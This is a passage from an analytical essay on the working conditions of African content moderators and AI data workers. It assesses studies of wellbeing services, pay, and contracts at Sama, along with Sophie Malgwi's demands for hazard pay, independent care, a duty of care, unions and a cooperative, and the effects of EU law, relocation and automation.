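Spence and DeMarco give a more favourable picture of such services. At the company they studied, 60.6% of moderators said the wellbeing service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% said it had improved their mental health. Those who used it had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Of the 89 who had moved into moderation from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved, possibly because the company had designed a service specifically for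 moderators.

Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025) goes further, crediting the service with "a real difference in improving their mental health". The paper doesn't support a claim that strong. People who used the service were not significantly less distressed than people who didn't, and a one-off survey cannot show that the service caused users' lower secondary trauma.

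The two studies are easier to reconcile on confidentiality. At the entertainment company, 69% of moderators had no worries about it, and those who did worry were more distressed. So a service that moderators trust may well do some good, but the interviewees in Africa said they had learned to avoid theirs. Abdelkadir and colleagues did not interview the counsellors or managers, who might dispute the claims about leaks.

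### Pay, hours and contracts

Malgwi's other 2026 study covers working conditions. Pidoux and colleagues, who include five members of the union's steering committee, mapped 17 firms that do moderation or data labelling, with operations across 43 of Africa's 55 countries. They then surveyed 81 workers, but the survey is mainly about Nairobi. Of the 66 who gave a location, 94% were in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama. Most of the sample (83%) was unemployed. The researchers call the survey exploratory and don't claim it is representative.

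All the questions were optional, so the number of respondents varies by question. Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 88.9% reported low pay, 85.7% high emotional stress and 82.5% fear of reprisal for speaking up. About three-quarters reported a lack of psychological support. The union helped write the questionnaire and recruited the respondents, so high figures are unsurprising. But the answers on pay, hours and contracts are more concrete, and a company could check them against its records.

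Pidoux and colleagues state that 72.4% of the 58 people who answered the question on pay earned $500 a month or less. Their breakdown implies that the share was 81%, because the 72.4% leaves out five people who earned under $100. The researchers put average earnings in Kenya at $590 a month.

Some 61% of respondents said they worked more than eight hours a day, whereas 44% had contracts for that many hours. Fifteen of 63 had contracts of less than three months, and 14 of those 15 had worked for Sama. Of the 20 people whose contracts had been renewed at least three times, 18 had worked for Sama.

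GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German government's development agency, describes similar problems in Africa and Asia, including short contracts and workers who avoid counselling for fear of losing their jobs. It draws on published research and consultations with experts and former moderators, so it adds less independent evidence than its length suggests. Its figure of $1.50 an hour, for example, comes from Gebrekidan. GIZ also describes moderators viewing gruesome material for 12 hours a day, seven days a week, whereas Malgwi reports eight hours a day, five days a week, in her own job.

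The most detailed evidence on a single employer comes from Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores companies on their working conditions. Its researchers interviewed 32 current or recent Sama workers in Kenya or Uganda. Sama took part and supplied documents, but did not allow site visits or a survey of all its staff. The assessment covers Sama's data labelling, not its former moderation work, so it can't show what Malgwi's conditions were like.

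Sama scored three out of ten in Fairwork's 2025 assessment, down from five in 2023. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that conditions got worse, because Fairwork awarded points partly for promises in 2023 but counted only what it could confirm in 2025. It could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 earlier commitments. Some things had improved. Contracts now lasted as long as the worker's project, Sama had dropped its screen-monitoring software, and its workplace illness policy covered mental health conditions caused by work.

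Fairwork found that Sama paid reliably and above the legal minimum, but below a living wage. Sama replied that it used a recognised method for calculating living wages, but the researchers objected that its version left out the cost of feeding dependants. In August 2025 the company raised its minimum salary in Kenya by about 2%, to 30,805 shillings (about $238) a month. That is about $1.40 an hour for a 40-hour week, slightly less than the basic rate that Gebrekidan reported for Facebook moderators.

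During the assessment, Sama also rewrote its overtime policy to count meetings, wellness sessions and correcting earlier tasks as working time, after workers complained that these could go unpaid. It promised to stop past grievances from affecting contract renewals, though Fairwork could not yet judge whether this worked. In total, the researchers recorded 22 changes or commitments. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same project, had found low wages, insecure work and harassment at Sama before any of these changes, so outside scrutiny does seem to have had some effect.

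Sama can also cite its certification as a B Corporation, which is given to companies that meet social and environmental standards. Sama (2025) announced in a press release that it had been recertified and that its score had risen by 19.9 points. It also highlighted a smaller carbon footprint and more renewable electricity, neither of which raises workers' pay.

Job security had improved least. As of October 2025, Sama gave none of these workers a permanent contract, even after several years, and paid no severance when it chose not to renew a temporary one. Between projects it "benched" people, so they waited without wages or benefits for a new contract that might not come. Workers told Fairwork that fear of being benched made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems.

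## What do Malgwi and colleagues demand, and what has come of it?

Malgwi and her colleagues want companies to treat content moderation as skilled and dangerous work, and to pay for it accordingly. Malgwi does not want it abolished. They also want independent mental health care, a legal duty of care on the platforms themselves, and freedom for moderators to organise and speak out. In an article she co-wrote with Anwar, Okinyi and others, Malgwi also calls for reasonable hours and protection against arbitrary dismissal. The campaign has had little success so far, and much of the work they hoped to improve has since left Nairobi.

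### Recognition as skilled work

Pidoux and colleagues describe the campaign as a "struggle for recognition", a term from the German philosopher Axel Honneth. Honneth argues that people need esteem from others to value themselves, and that they gain or lose much of it through work. On this view, a dispute about pay is also about whether society recognises what the workers contribute. Pidoux and colleagues compare moderators' abilities to skills that employers have long taken for granted in women, as if they were natural rather than learned.

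Malgwi and colleagues want data work reclassified as a skilled occupation. Kenya sets some of its minimum wages by occupation, so a recognised grade could raise pay directly. It would also give a union something specific to bargain over.

Some of the skills that Pidoux and colleagues list are more convincing than others. Knowledge of a language and its politics is plainly a skill that companies need. But Pidoux and colleagues also count mental resilience and adaptability, and they say workers show adaptability partly by staying beyond their contracted hours. Employers could use both against moderators, by treating someone who goes home on time as less competent and someone who develops PTSD as having failed at the job. Malgwi complains in her 2025 proposal that companies offer only cursory "resilience training".

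### Pay that reflects the risk

In *Why Cooperatives for Content Moderators and Tech Workers in Africa?*, a December 2024 essay from the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, Malgwi says that moderators in Europe and the United States earn more than $20 an hour, while she and her colleagues in Kenya earned $1.50 for the same job. That thirteenfold difference is much larger than the difference in living costs.

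Malgwi wants pay to rise with the intensity and danger of the work. In her conference abstract, she writes that PTSD diagnoses "became bargaining chips for hazard pay", but she names no employer that agreed to pay it. Hazard pay tied to a diagnosis would reach people only after they were ill and would give companies a reason to contest every diagnosis. A supplement for everyone who reviews disturbing material would avoid both problems and give companies a financial reason to expose fewer people to it.

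Higher pay could also keep people in a job that is harming them. In *The Silent Toll of AI Safety*, Malgwi describes a "golden handcuff effect", in which graduates with few other well-paid options feel unable to leave even as their health deteriorates. Hazard pay would strengthen this effect unless it came with limits on exposure.

### Care that the employer doesn't control

Malgwi's 2025 proposal, *A Mental Health Intervention for Data Workers*, calls for a programme that could grow to cover moderators, annotators and labellers. It draws on her clinical training and interviews with fellow moderators. Malgwi asks Meta and other platforms that benefit from the work to pay for comprehensive care and invites outside funders and institutions to help her run it.

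The care would be "trauma-informed", meaning that clinicians plan it around the effects of trauma and try not to make patients relive events needlessly. Her abstract describes a pilot "Collective Care Program" that combines therapy with campaigning for platform accountability and workplace reforms that take account of gender. She also wants clinicians to develop methods specifically for moderators, and hopes to learn from people who support emergency workers, human rights investigators and war correspondents. She says an outsourcing company may instead offer a room with a beanbag chair, or 15 minutes with a counsellor who doesn't understand the job.

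Moderators have described distrusting company counsellors, and independent care is meant to overcome this. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) quotes a former Sama worker, whom it calls Grace, as saying that the company's counsellors were "the same people that were hanging out with the top management during lunch." If Meta paid a clinic directly, some moderators would presumably distrust the clinic too. A fund that the platforms pay into but don't manage would deal with this better.

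The programme seems to be at an early stage. In April 2026 Malgwi was still seeking money and clinical partners, and described a service offering peer support and professional help as her "ultimate goal". She has not published how many people the pilot treated or whether they improved, so there is no evidence yet that her approach works better than company counselling.

### A duty of care that reaches the client

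Malgwi wants laws that give technology companies a duty of care for the psychological welfare of their outsourced workers, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. This matters because a contractor can hire counsellors, but the client may decide what content workers review, how software tracks them and how much money is available. Pidoux and colleagues cite earlier research showing that conditions at outsourcing companies can improve when clients demand it.

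Grace's account suggests how much control a client can have. She told Arends that Sama staff used Meta's software for everything except attendance, and that Meta's system recorded even their bathroom breaks. Yet Meta maintained that Sama was the employer.

French law has imposed a similar duty since 2017. It requires very large French companies to identify and prevent serious harm at their subsidiaries and at subcontractors with which they have an established relationship. That would cover Teleperformance, the French company that bought Majorel in 2023, but not Meta.

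Kenya's parliament has instead voted to make the contractor alone responsible for workers' claims. In November 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. This shows the weakness of parliament's approach, because people with claims against Sama may now have to compete with its other creditors for whatever is left.

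### Freedom to speak and organise

Malgwi recalls that a few days after Sama hired her, managers put several recruits in a room and had them sign a confidentiality agreement within minutes. She remembers a clause threatening up to 20 years in jail for disclosing that she worked for Facebook. A private contract cannot create a prison sentence, so the clause may have referred to a criminal law or been an empty threat. Either way, it worked, and she told people that she was a translator or worked in customer service.

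Pidoux and colleagues asked workers about problems at work, and two-thirds of the 63 who answered mentioned strict confidentiality agreements. Companies have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, because moderators and labellers see users' private material. But an agreement could protect users' data while letting workers discuss their pay, hours and health with a doctor, lawyer or union.

Pidoux and colleagues write that problems with the government have also prevented the African Content Moderators Union from registering and cut it off from independent funding. They add that the industry has blacklisted several of the union's spokespeople and that at least three have no stable job. They don't name the companies or describe how the blacklisting works, so this claim is hard to check.

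Malgwi says technology companies and governments often argue that such a union would scare off investors. She also found that older workers' organisations were used to traditional employment and did not always understand platform work. Some have still helped. The Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported the moderators when they formed their union in 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and Malgwi's abstract describes moderators organising through it.

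That union belongs to UNI Global Union, an international federation that also backs the African Tech Workers Rising campaign. The federation's *Organizing for justice in the digital supply chain* calls for a binding, sector-wide agreement committing technology companies to living wages, safe jobs and the right to organise. An agreement that covered every country would make it harder for a company to escape a union by moving the work.

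### A cooperative instead of a contractor

Malgwi has also co-founded the Gammayyar African Tech Workers Cooperative in Nigeria, which could compete with the outsourcing companies. Workers would own and govern it, so they could set their own pace and decide how to spend the income. Malgwi wants the cooperative to treat mental health care as an ordinary running cost and to set pay that reflects the risks of the work.

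The idea of a moderators' cooperative is fairly new. In December 2024 the platform-cooperative advocate Trebor Scholz still listed one among those that "should exist". In *Can co-ops address AI labour inequities in East Africa?*, he expected it to have difficulty organising isolated workers, competing with companies such as Sama that marketed themselves as ethical, and getting software secure enough to protect clients' data.

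Most of the obstacles Malgwi lists are financial. Buyers choose the cheapest vendor over the most ethical one, worker-led businesses lack capital and contacts, and regulators rarely take psychological harm into account. If regulators did, cheap vendors would have to bear costs that the cooperative already bears by choice.

The cooperative probably has no clients. Malgwi names none in her April 2026 essay, and she says it needs partnerships "that open access to clients and markets" to become viable. She gives no membership figure. She writes in her abstract that the cooperative pools mental healthcare, which implies that it has some members, but it may be closer to a mutual-aid group than a working contractor.

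A cooperative might be able to cover its costs. If it won a contract at the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, it could pay its members $4 an hour and have $8.50 left for care, supervision, equipment and offices. But that rate comes from one contract, and a buyer with a cheaper offer has little reason to match it.

Worker ownership would not make the material less disturbing either. A cooperative competing on price would face the same pressure to work fast as any other contractor. If it took on work in Kenya under the rules parliament passed in August 2026, it would itself have to answer its workers' claims for psychological injury.

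### Did Malgwi's testimony change European law?

TIME credits Malgwi with helping to influence the European Union's Platform Work Directive, a law on the employment status and rights of people who work through digital platforms. She testified at the European Parliament in February 2024 about her insomnia and the paranoia she feels when she sees men with small children. The Parliament approved the law two months later.

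Malgwi is unlikely to have had much influence on the directive, given when she spoke. The European Commission had proposed it more than two years earlier, in December 2021. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a first deal in December 2023 and a revised one on 8 February 2024. The Parliament then passed the directive by 554 votes to 56. Malgwi may have made some members more aware of moderators, but the negotiators had done most of their work before she spoke, and the vote was not close.

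The directive covers only work performed in the EU, so it doesn't protect anyone in Nairobi. TIME says the directive will help content moderators in Europe, but that depends on who employs them. The text defines a digital labour platform as a business that provides a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them.

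Facebook doesn't obviously fit this definition, because its users aren't asking it to supply anyone's labour. An outsourcing company might fit it, since it moderates at Meta's request and may track its staff with software. The directive also protects people hired through subcontractors, but only if a digital labour platform is further up the chain. Courts may have to decide whether moderation contractors qualify.

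Even if they do, the directive's best-known provision would add little, because it presumes that platform workers are employees, and outsourced moderators often have employment contracts already. A less prominent rule could help them more by forbidding platforms to use automated monitoring in a way that puts undue pressure on workers or endangers their mental health. This is close to Malgwi's complaint about "algorithmic trauma". Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so it is too early to judge its effect on moderators.

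### Work that leaves

Meta moved its African moderation out of Kenya, but the problems that the Kenyan moderators were suing over continued. In April 2025 the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that around 150 people were moderating for Meta in Accra, Ghana, through Majorel. Moderators there described depression, anxiety and drug use, and their pay was about £64 a month before bonuses.

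A year later Nairobi also lost much of its other work for Meta. Most of the people Sama dismissed in April 2026 had worked on what TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* calls a content and data annotation contract. According to *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract* (Booth, 2026), many were training AI, and they had six days' notice. Grace, for example, worked from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. training Meta's AI products, including its smart glasses.

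The dismissals followed a scandal over intimate footage captured by those glasses, which the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet had reported on in February. Booth writes that some Kenyan annotators had to view recordings of wearers using the toilet or having sex. Grace told Arends that Meta emptied the work queues on the night the story came out, and that the company then began looking for people who might have talked to the journalists. She also said she and her colleagues heard that Meta ended the contract because of the story. Her account of Meta's motive is second-hand, and neither company answered Arends's questions. But a worker who saw this would have good reason to stay silent, whatever the confidentiality agreement said.

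### Would regulation drive the jobs away?

These events support the main objection to Malgwi's demands, that companies will leave any country that makes moderation expensive or legally risky. TIME reported in 2024 that Meta and others were looking for contractors outside Kenya after the lawsuits there. Sama has also cited lawsuits as it liquidates. Clients also have many contractors to choose from. Arends cites a March 2026 report by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, which found that almost 500 companies collect or label data for AI. Even speaking a rare language gives workers only limited protection, because a contractor can bring speakers to another country, as Sama did in Nairobi.

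However, a lenient government may not keep the jobs either. President Ruto promised to shield Sama from lawsuits, but Meta still ended its contract 16 months later. If Grace is right about the reason, Nairobi lost the work mainly because of bad publicity rather than labour law.

Malgwi's answer is to organise across Africa, so that companies face similar pressure wherever they go. She told TIME that "Big Tech will have no option but to do the right thing," which is too confident, since companies could also move to Asia or automate. But organising across countries is the right kind of answer to the objection. A duty that applied wherever a platform sells advertising would be even harder to avoid, because Meta can leave a Nairobi office more easily than it can give up a whole market.

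### Are these good jobs by local standards?

Defenders of outsourcing also argue that the jobs pay better than the alternatives. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, said paying substantially more would distort local labour markets, an argument the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre mentions in its account of the Motaung case. Malgwi partly agrees about the alternatives. She describes these jobs as among the few well-paid office jobs open to young graduates in many African tech markets.

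Janah's worry about distortion seems exaggerated for a company that employed at most a few thousand people in a city of more than four million. The claim that the jobs lift people out of poverty is more important and harder to assess. Sama used to say that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years and that it wanted them to move on within two. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, questions whether this happened. It didn't for Grace, who earned 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month before tax after more than a decade at the company. One worker's case can't disprove an average, but hers shows that the job did not always lead to a better one.

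A job can also be better than unemployment and still be unfair. If a company could prevent an injury cheaply, the worker's lack of better options doesn't excuse the company for not preventing it. The comparison with local wages leaves out future losses. Someone who earns more for two years and is then too ill to work may end up worse off than someone who took a lower-paid job.

### Will automation make the demands irrelevant?

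Malgwi considers it settled that someone must guard digital spaces, and she assumes that this will be a person, but Meta is already handing much of the work to software. If software can reliably review the worst material, using it protects moderators better than any amount of counselling, and it would be perverse to keep exposing them to that material just to preserve their jobs.

Automation would weaken some of her demands more than others. Moderators have less power to bargain over pay and recognition as skilled workers when the company needs fewer of them. But people who are already ill will still need treatment, and those who lose their jobs to software will need severance pay. If Meta expects to stop using human moderators within a few years, it would have fewer of them to protect in the meantime, so proper care would cost less.

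Training AI may not offer a secure alternative. Arends cites a forecast by the consultancy Global Insight Services that the data annotation market's revenue will grow from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $10.2 billion in 2034, but much of that revenue could go to specialists or software companies. Many of the people Sama dismissed in April 2026 were already doing AI training.
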